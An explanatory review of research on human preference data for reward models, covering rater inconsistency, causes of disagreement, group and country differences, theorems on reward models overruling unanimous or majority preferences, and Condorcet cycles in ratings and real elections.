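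The 57% is a share of the contradictions, not of all ratings. In four-fifths of the 683 pairs, people stayed within 15 points of their earlier score. The researchers also sorted the cases largely by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 are greetings, thanks and the like, and the other 7 are questions of fact. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. So there is least evidence about the prompts where aggregation matters most. Even the greeting's scores may reflect the other responses shown with it. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to an opening prompt, so a reply that deserved 100 beside duller ones might get 10 beside a warmer one.

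### What a consistency filter removes

For harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made nearly the same request.

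They considered three pairs equivalent. Raters' scores for the two versions in these pairs were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four more pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse than the other, but raters scored the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons.

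Lapses of attention can't easily explain all of this, since the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks. But the paired prompts may not be equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps" and leaves out that assurance. A rater could reasonably find the second more worrying, and 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, compared with only 5% on a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves advise that adding or removing information creates a different item.

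Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater. They grouped the prompts by theme and divided the variance of a rater's scores within each theme by the variance expected from grouping that rater's scores at random. A ratio near zero means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near one means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random group.

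They split the raters at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Keeping only that half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. They also simulated panels of five raters, taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, which matches the two counts added together. A developer who kept only the more consistent half would see about 11% of the labels change. Some of those would presumably change even if the developer dropped half the raters at random, since majority votes of five raters are unreliable on borderline prompts.

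This filter probably removes more than noise. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 10 would have a ratio of zero. Another rater might read each prompt closely and, within both themes, give 90 to the dangerous requests and 10 to the harmless ones. That rater's ratio would be about one, so the filter would treat them as inconsistent, even though they might give the same scores next week. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater has good reason to vary their scores within a theme.

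The ratio also has a −0.65 correlation with a rater's average harm score, so people who see less harm are much more likely to fail the filter, whether they are careless or judge case by case. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict the ratio, which is some evidence that the filter wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. But it would shift the balance between strict and permissive people, which the vote is supposed to settle. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

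A filter based on true repeats would be fairer to unusual views, because someone who always gives the same unpopular answer passes. It could also change which response wins. Suppose 100 people judge the necklace responses. Thirty-five want the short one, 25 want the long one, and 40 have no opinion but tick the longer response three times out of four because it looks more thorough. The long response wins by 55 votes to 45, although most people with an opinion prefer the short one. If the 40 had tossed fair coins, they would only have narrowed the short response's lead. An aggregation rule that satisfies every axiom would still return the long response, because its guarantees apply to the recorded answers, so in a case like this valid measurement does come before aggregation.

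Even a filter like this makes mistakes. A rater who picks the longer response three times out of four gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, so it takes many repeats to distinguish this rater from someone with a mild preference. A person torn between two values may also change their answer, so removing everyone who wavers would leave the decision to people who never see the other side. The one genuine preference among the 44 PRISM cases came from someone who gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

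### Disagreements over length, format and safety

Zhang and colleagues start from the opposite suspicion, that developers throw away real preferences as noise. Besides MultiPref, they studied HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. By their definition, raters disagreed on 24% of these pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref. They read samples of the disagreements and recorded the likely causes. Many had more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

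| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

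Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes, not their mistakes. But their method makes that conclusion hard to avoid, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, which don't show whether a rater was tired or had no opinion. The category closest to rater mistakes, errors in a response, covers both raters who missed a false statement and raters who noticed it but cared less. If two responses differ mainly in length, raters may disagree because they prefer different lengths or because they have no preference and choose at random. The labeling also involved judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently labeled 50 new examples from each dataset.

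The strength of the raters' preferences is better evidence that many of these disagreements are real. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better. Indifferent raters would have little reason to answer like that. Some of these disagreements may still be noise, since about a quarter of the strong preferences in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest didn't last three days.

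If Zhang and colleagues are broadly right, the most common cause of disagreement is length, which is a matter of neither error nor values. It plays a part in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs (38% of 39%), while safety plays a part in about 6%. Some people do prefer short answers, but a user can ask for one, and preferences that differ only over length won't produce a Condorcet cycle if everyone has a favorite length. Social choice theory can therefore be of little use even when a disagreement is sincere. The zeros for HelpSteer2 suggest that the share of disagreements involving values depends heavily on which prompts a developer collects.

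Standard reward models don't distinguish very well between pairs of responses that raters disagree about and pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the five-point helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, using labels aggregated across raters. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed, and by 1.34 when they held strong opposing preferences. Training on every rater's label didn't solve the problem. Reward models that predict a spread of opinion for each response scored 0.16 higher at identifying contested pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

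*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and argues that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), as an expression of human pluralism. It recommends choosing raters who reflect the target population and publishing each rater's answers, which the makers of HelpSteer2 did only in a later update. Someone who suspects that the variation is mostly noise should want the same data, because averaging hides both careless raters and minorities.

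### Differences between groups and countries

When raters answer each question only once, researchers can still look for lasting differences by comparing groups. If one group chooses A more often than another, beyond what chance would produce, then people can't all have the same probability of choosing A. Such comparisons find only part of the variance in these probabilities, because people within a group differ too. Even a difference that most people would call a clear divide can also explain a small percentage of the disagreement. If half the population picks A 60% of the time and the other half 40%, the difference adds only 0.01 to the variance and explains 2 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement, or 4%.

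In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

Predicting individual raters is a stronger test. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a person's own ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of 19.5 points. When they gave it the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.6 points. If all the disagreement were noise, a person's own ratings wouldn't help. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since a rater who gives almost everything an 80 is easy to predict whatever their values. Li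 and colleagues treat the disagreement as structured, while Ghafouri and colleagues find artifacts in the same data. Both can be right, because a person's own ratings improve the predictions, but the remaining error of nearly 20 points could include a lot of noise.

PRISM also shows signs of group differences. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by participants' ratings and found that one model fell seven places when they counted only people in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only people in Africa. The top ten also changed across random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain part of the movement. Groups also raise different subjects, but this doesn't fully explain the differences, because ratings still differed when people asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

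Features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variance in PRISM scores. This is consistent with the large role of length in MultiPref, because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer. The 6% of score variance also isn't directly comparable to the 38% of disagreements, since scores also vary because some responses are plainly better than others.

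The most telling result comes from a simulation by Kirk and colleagues in which 100 people in the United States picked a model for everyone. Non-white participants tended to be worse off when the 100 were all white than when they were a representative sample. If people differed only by random error, it wouldn't matter who chose. Even the best choice for the United States was people's favorite only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, but this finding is less informative because people who all leaned toward the same model but rated erratically could produce that figure as easily as people who were truly divided.

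Newer datasets also draw on people from several countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. In *CARE* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese judged responses to questions about their own cultures, and ratings within each group were highly correlated. This is consistent with people in each culture judging by shared standards, so a developer who pooled the three groups might mistake cultural differences for noise. But most of the CARE raters were international students, who may be more alike than people in their home countries.

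*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) draws on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five independent judgments per sample. Its instructions settle some questions in advance, for example by telling raters to penalize a response in the wrong language. The independent judgments can show how often raters disagree with each other, but measuring how often they disagree with themselves requires giving some raters the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

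## Whether reward models overrule unanimous and majority preferences

A reward model can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the second and every recorded judgment reflects a genuine preference. The Borda result rules this out only if each response's score can be adjusted independently, but real reward models compute their scores from shared parameters.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case of shared parameters, a linear reward model. It scores a response by multiplying each of the response's numerical features by a weight and adding up the results. They assume that each rater also judges responses this way, with their own weights. A linear reward that respects every unanimous preference therefore always exists, because any single rater's weights produce one.

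Their theorem shows that training may not find one. It covers any loss that can be lower than it is when the two responses score equally, and that is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's. The Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions. For every such loss, there are some raters and responses for which the best-fitting linear reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even if the developer has each rater's complete ranking.

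### Three raters and four responses

An example adapted from their construction shows what goes wrong. Suppose a developer describes responses by length and accuracy, both measured relative to response C. Raters 1 and 2 mildly prefer longer responses and care four times as much about accuracy. Rater 3 cares only about length and prefers shorter responses.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted score |
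|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

All three raters prefer D to C and split two to one on every other pair. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their judgments gives a weight of about 0.32 on length and 0.22 on accuracy, so D scores lower than C. The fit also overrules the majority, since raters 1 and 2 both rank the responses A, B, D, C.

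This happens because the reward model has only two weights to fit six comparisons. A and B differ only in length, and two of the three raters chose A, so the model can predict this only by favoring length. B leads C by one unit on each feature, so its score lead is the sum of the two weights. The lead that best predicts a two-to-one split is log 2, or about 0.69, so the sum can't be much larger than that, and length makes up more than half of it. If accuracy had four times the weight of length, the model would predict either too little support for A over B or too much for B over C. Reversing C and D adds little prediction error by comparison, because they are nearly identical.

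A gap of 0.004 points would hardly affect a trained model. If D were five times as far from C in the same direction, the error would disappear, because the unanimous votes would shift the weights enough to score D above C. But the developer might fit the reward model to the four responses in the table and later use it to score a new response, E, which is 2 units shorter than C and 1 unit more accurate. Every rater would clearly prefer E, but the reward model scores it 0.41 points below C. With β at 5 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would give C almost eight times as often as E. So a violation that is negligible on the training data can be serious on responses the data didn't cover.

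### A limit on the size of the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the same thing can happen with only one rater if the developer limits how large the weights can be. Suppose the rater has weights (0.2, 1) and compares three responses with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values a at 0.2, c at 0.08 and b at 0, so ranks them a, c, b.

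Now suppose the reward's weights must have length 1, meaning that their squares add up to 1. The weights with the smallest Bradley–Terry loss are about (0.998, 0.055). They score a at 1.00, b at 0 and c at −0.09, which puts b above c. The rater's own weights, shrunk slightly to length 1, get every pair right but have a higher loss:

| Rater's preference | Loss with the rater's own weights | Loss with the best-fitting weights |
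|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.89 | 1.34 |

The responses a and b are far apart, so pointing the weights toward a produces a large lead on two of the three comparisons. Ranking c above b would reduce the loss on the third comparison only slightly, because those two responses are close together. Any weights of length 1 that put c above b have a total loss of at least 1.49. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights' length to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons between distant responses and to directions that come up often in the data.

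Without the limit, the developer could multiply the rater's own weights by 50. The preferred response would then lead by 10, 6 and 4 points in the three comparisons, and the total loss would fall to about 0.02. With a single consistent rater, larger weights eventually get every comparison right.

When raters disagree, their opposing votes limit the weights even if the developer sets no limit. If two of three raters prefer one response, a lead of 0.69 gives an average loss of 0.64 per judgment. A lead of 10 gives an average loss of 3.33, because the model assigns almost no probability to the response that a third of the raters prefer. If the disputed comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, no weight can grow very large without raising the loss. The weights then have to be divided among the comparisons, as in the example with one rater.

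With one rater, there are no conflicting preferences to combine, but the reward still contradicts the only person who voted. The theorem is therefore evidence of a more basic problem, which is that a model with few parameters makes mistakes and the loss determines which ones. Disagreement among raters can cause this problem, but a developer might fix it with a better model or better data, without changing the voting rule.

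### Larger models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible doesn't rule out violations. They keep the voters linear but let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree, and show that a broad class of losses, including Bradley–Terry, can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

In their construction, two thirds of the voters care only about one feature, x, and the rest care only about another, y. Across the responses, each increase in x comes with a larger decrease in y. A reward that penalizes x + y then reproduces the best possible scores, because responses with more x have a lower total. The construction adds one response with slightly more of both features than another. Every voter prefers the added response, but the reward scores it lower because it penalizes both increases.

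They prove a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

In these theorems, the model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make it fail. The polynomial construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, and the number for neural networks grows with the cube of the width. A developer instead starts with a collected dataset and can choose a larger model. A model flexible enough to score every judged response separately would satisfy the Borda result's main assumption, and with enough comparisons it would respect unanimity on those responses. The theorems don't show that any particular commercial reward model fails.

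More flexibility can also make a reward model worse. Reward models often consist of a language model that turns each response into features and a small final layer that turns the features into a score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the avoidable loss of such a model into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people treat differently, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from comparisons that no single score can reproduce, such as majority cycles, and richer features expose more of them. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

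A developer can also change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards always respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally, the two responses are always the same distance apart, and at least two voters have different priorities. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody has compared. With such balanced data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the weight vector and how closely its direction matches the voter's own. If the reward ranked a pair against everyone's preference, the developer could turn the vector toward the direction every voter prefers without changing its length. This would lower every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have minimized it.

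The developer can easily make the distances equal by dividing each difference between two responses by its length before computing the loss, which doesn't change what any linear voter prefers. Covering every direction is harder and may require reweighting or new comparisons. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy give an example where the directions are uniform but unequal distances still cause a violation.

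Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. Suppose 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another. Majority consistency requires the reward to match the 51%'s preferences completely, and to switch to the other group's if two voters in a hundred change sides. Many developers would prefer a reward somewhere between the two.

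### Majorities of one

Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but no rule that relies only on these labels can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward can agree with every majority, so the rule has to overrule at least one. A majority label is the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 100 to 0, so the rule has no information about which majority was unanimous.

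Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well if it violates such basic axioms. They answer that developers usually collect only one judgment per comparison. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, and the reward model can give each response any score, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The first means that if one ranking agrees with all the labels, the reward model returns it. The second means that if one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest score.

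The proof works because a single vote acts as a majority label, and training on majority labels follows the Copeland rule when scores are unrestricted.

But each "majority" in this theorem is one person's judgment. Suppose 60% of the population ranks three responses A, B, C and 40% ranks them C, B, A. The majority's ranking is A, B, C. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, all three labels match the majority 22% of the time and form a cycle 24% of the time. In the other 54% of cases, the labels form a consistent ranking that contradicts the population's majority on at least one pair, and the theorem guarantees that the reward model will reproduce that ranking. If one rater instead ranks all the responses to a prompt, the theorem guarantees only that the reward model will reproduce that person's ranking.

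A real reward model would usually do better, because it also learns from similar prompts that other people judged. But then the theorem no longer applies, because several people have in effect judged the same kind of pair and the model can't score each response independently. So the theorem is a weak explanation for RLHF's success. It guarantees agreement only with the recorded labels. A developer who wanted agreement with the population would need more raters or a model that generalizes well across prompts.

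Unanimity can still fail in this setting. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward model gives all three the same score, although the only person who compared A with B preferred A. Xiao and colleagues don't consider this serious. They are more concerned that the good results are "largely incidental", because they depend on developers being unwilling to pay for a second judgment of each pair. They recommend training on majority labels when several people judge each pair, and prove that this also satisfies unanimity when rankings are complete and scores are unrestricted.

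They also question whether axioms about rankings are enough for a language model, which produces responses with different probabilities. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the model should give that response 60% of the time, which no ranking can express. They propose that if some set of probabilities matches the recorded split in preferences for every pair of responses, the model should use those probabilities. RLHF satisfies this requirement when the developer converts scores directly into probabilities, but it fails a related one about preserving the preferences of separate groups.

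### The cost of enforcing the axioms

Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The developer needs to know only which preferences are unanimous and which response each majority prefers, and a computer can apply the rule efficiently. The rule assumes that every rater's ranking comes from a linear reward, since otherwise there may be no ranking that meets its conditions.

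Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and measure how far the axioms push a reward away from a linear one. They let each response have its own correction, so that

score = weighted sum of features + correction

and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. For example, if three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward based on length can rank them only from shortest to longest or the reverse. Suppose everyone likes the middle one best and the longest second. With a weight of 1 on length, adding slightly more than 1 to the middle response's score gives the right ranking.

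The axioms always hold with these corrections, provided the developer first drops enough majority preferences to break any cycles. But the corrections exist only for responses that people have judged, so the developer has to score new responses with the linear part alone, which may violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong.

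They tested this on a dataset from Google DeepMind in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model about a topic under discussion. They took 500 of these groups and represented each statement by up to 768 features from a standard text-embedding model. They then compared the linear part of their reward with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit:

| Features | Unanimous preferences reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences reversed, new method | Other majorities reversed, Bradley–Terry | Other majorities reversed, new method |
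|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

On this data, with all 768 features, the new method reversed far fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit. With fewer features, it still respected more majorities but fewer unanimous preferences, even though it was designed to enforce the axioms and almost everybody accepts the one about unanimity. The likely reason is that every vote contributes to the Bradley–Terry loss, so reversing a preference shared by all five people is penalized more than reversing a three-to-two majority. The new method doesn't distinguish narrow majorities from unanimous ones, so it can reverse a unanimous preference to preserve a narrow majority.

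The good results with 768 features also call for some caution, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting. A model with that many features can match 500 small elections closely without predicting the next one any better. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after 100 steps and kept each of its weights between −1 and 1. The one-rater example shows that a limit on the weights can cause violations by itself, so part of the gap may come from these settings.

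### How often violations occur and whether they do harm

In this dataset, the Bradley–Terry fit often overruled non-unanimous majorities but rarely overruled unanimous preferences. The reported rates imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, so with 768 features the fit reversed a unanimous preference on roughly one pair in 180. It reversed a non-unanimous majority on about one pair in six. Both kinds of reversal became rarer as the number of features grew, as one would expect if the main cause is a model that is too simple.

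Commercial reward models differ from this one in ways that could matter a lot. Their developers usually adjust the features during training instead of taking them from an existing model, and the models score answers to all kinds of requests. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with the same linear model fitted to one person's rankings. If that model made just as many mistakes, the violations would have little to do with combining people's preferences.

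Reversing a unanimous vote doesn't always make a reward model's score worse. Four raters who have no opinion and choose at random between two responses will all agree one time in eight. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs may be right to overrule them. The case for respecting unanimity is stronger when the panel is large or its members feel strongly.

None of this work tests whether repairing the violations makes a language model better. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform RLHF. Nasipuri and colleagues don't train a language model on their reward. By the two tests for a binding guarantee, violations do occur, at least in simple models fitted to real votes, but there is no evidence yet that preventing them would improve a chatbot more than ordinary work on the reward model would. That work should reduce violations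 of unanimity anyway, because a reward model that contradicts a preference everyone really shares is making an error, and a more accurate model should make fewer of them.

### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy concede that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. If each rater has an independent 90% chance of preferring A, all of them prefer A 35% of the time with ten raters, but only about three times in 100,000 with a hundred. With that many raters, a guarantee that requires unanimity would hardly ever apply.

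They reply that the voters need not be people. When a developer trains a model on written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each principle can act as a voter that prefers whichever response meets it better. If three principles rank responses independently, they all agree on a quarter of pairs. Unanimity then requires the reward model to give the higher score to a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful. It is hard to imagine anyone defending a reward model that gave it the lower score. The linear assumption is also more plausible here, because some evidence suggests that language models represent certain high-level concepts as directions in feature space.

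This is a good answer for a short list of principles but a weaker one for a long list, since ten independent principles would all rank only about one pair in 500 the same way. Majority consistency also loses most of its appeal when the voters are principles. A clear recipe for a nerve agent might be more helpful and more honest than a refusal, but a model shouldn't give it just because two principles out of three favor it.

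When the voters are principles, a developer can also satisfy unanimity without a new voting rule by training a separate score for each principle and adding the scores with positive weights. If every score is higher for A than for B, the sum must be too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses such weighted sums to combine people's preferences and cites Harsanyi's theorem as the justification.

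Doing the same for people requires enough judgments from each person to learn their preferences separately. Anthropic's HH dataset has nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater on average, but PRISM has only about 18. This is much less of an obstacle for principles, because a language model can judge as many pairs as the developer is willing to pay for. But if a response gets the wrong score for one principle, such as harmlessness, the sum can still rank it above a response that is better by every principle.

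## Whether majority preferences form cycles

If a reward model overrules a majority because it has too few features, a developer can give it more. This doesn't work for a Condorcet cycle, where majorities prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. A score that agreed with all of them would have to satisfy

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

so A would have to score higher than itself.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses is tied, some score agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities put the responses in a single ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking agree with every majority. Checking groups of three responses is enough, because the responses in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves.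 For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which completes a cycle of A, B and C, or A beats C, which completes a cycle of A, C and D.

Standard training still produces scores when majority preferences form a cycle. If every majority is two to one and the developer collects each comparison equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a fifty-fifty split on every pair. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect chance variation in training to leave one response slightly ahead, which would bias the model toward it for no good reason. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the result depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. For example, if the dataset lacks comparisons of C with A, A gets the highest score even though most people prefer C to A.

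### Random raters and long lists of responses

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues prove that, for *n* responses, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the list of responses grows. They assume that:

- there are at least three raters, and their number stays fixed while the number of responses grows;
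- each rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, with no ties or contradictions;
- raters draw their rankings independently from the same probability distribution;
- that distribution is a Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight, and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

A Luce model gives each response a weight. A rater picks a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. If responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a rater ranks them in that order with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

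The equal-weights case shows why cycles become so common. Three raters who rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in 18. A list of 300 responses contains 100 separate groups of three, so the chance that none of these groups has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Counting overlapping groups too would make the chance of finding no cycle even smaller.

But these cycles come from having few raters. Under the Luce model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of each weight as the score. Liu and colleagues also prove that preferences of this kind contain no cycles. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the majority votes of three raters form a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and those of 101 raters less than 0.1% of the time. A developer who collected enough comparisons from such people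 could recover the weights, and the reward model would agree with the majority of the population on every pair. So the theorem shows that a small panel's votes on a long list will contain a cycle, but not that the population's preferences do.

Unlike these raters, real ones judge a few responses each rather than hundreds, and the contradictory ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that many don't have a fixed ranking. A shared distribution also rules out lasting groups with different tastes, and such groups might produce cycles that persist in a large population. Liu and colleagues simulated populations that could include such groups, choosing at random what share of each population held each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the populations had a cycle, but the shares in a real population aren't set at random.

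Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, keeps the number of options fixed and lets the number of voters grow. An adversary tries to make a cycle as likely as possible by choosing each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each vote is drawn independently. Xia proves that the probability of a cycle either shrinks exponentially as voters are added or doesn't vanish. It shrinks if no mixture of the permitted distributions produces a majority cycle, even when ties are broken to complete one. The Luce model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 meets this condition. Equal weights don't, because every pair is tied, and the chance of a cycle among three options approaches about 9% as voters are added. If there are three equal factions whose rankings together form a cycle, adding voters makes a majority cycle more certain. Whether cycles matter therefore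 depends on people's actual preferences, which neither theorem can determine.

### A cycle below a clear winner

A set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats each of the others by majority vote. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%, but D beats A with 53%, B with 52% and C with 51%. Because of the cycle, no score can agree with all six majorities, but a score can still rank D first.

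A Condorcet winner also disappears much more slowly than cycles appear. With an odd number of raters *m*, Liu and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner among *n* responses falls in proportion to

n^(1 − 2m/(m + 1))

For three raters, the chance that a list of *n* responses has a winner is roughly proportional to one over the square root of *n*, so a list four times as long has about half the chance. Three raters who rank 100 responses at random will almost certainly produce a cycle, but about 26% of the time there is still a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The result about winners also depends less on raters sharing a distribution, since it holds even if some raters have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the Luce model.

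A cycle is a more serious problem for a developer when it leaves no response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Training favors the responses with the highest scores, so a cycle among mediocre ones has little effect on what users see.

### Elections and opinion surveys

Political scientists have looked for cycles in real votes for decades. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed their work and found opinions of the paradox ranging from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". Much of the earlier evidence, including work by William Gehrlein, came from simulated voters.

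Larger collections of real votes now exist. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how many have a Condorcet winner:

| Source of votes | Number of votes held | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Online polls, mostly small | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |

The online polls are the closest in size to a panel of raters. Those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the 26% without a winner may have had a tie, which is common in small groups, so at most 26% had a cycle at the top.

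Both of the US elections in which no candidate beat every other head-to-head had cycles. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and found only one election, the 2011 presidential election in Peru, in which no candidate beat every other one-on-one. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups. Cycles among options that lost to a winner were also rare. Of 8,099 groups of three options, five formed a cycle.

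Single-peaked preferences are part of the explanation. Voters who judge parties by their distance along one left–right scale can't produce a cycle, just as people who each have a favorite length of response can't. Real voters follow this pattern only approximately, but that seems to be enough. In the 2017 Dutch election, the survey found that D66 beat the VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by only 376 to 368. Even so, a slightly different sample would be unlikely to produce a cycle, because that would take many more people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents did. For most elections in the study, Barbaro and Kurella found no cycles in 10,000 resamples.

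They also found that 93.4% of Borda winners were Condorcet winners. Since standard reward learning approximates the Borda rule, a reward model trained on preferences like these would usually rank the majority's choice first.

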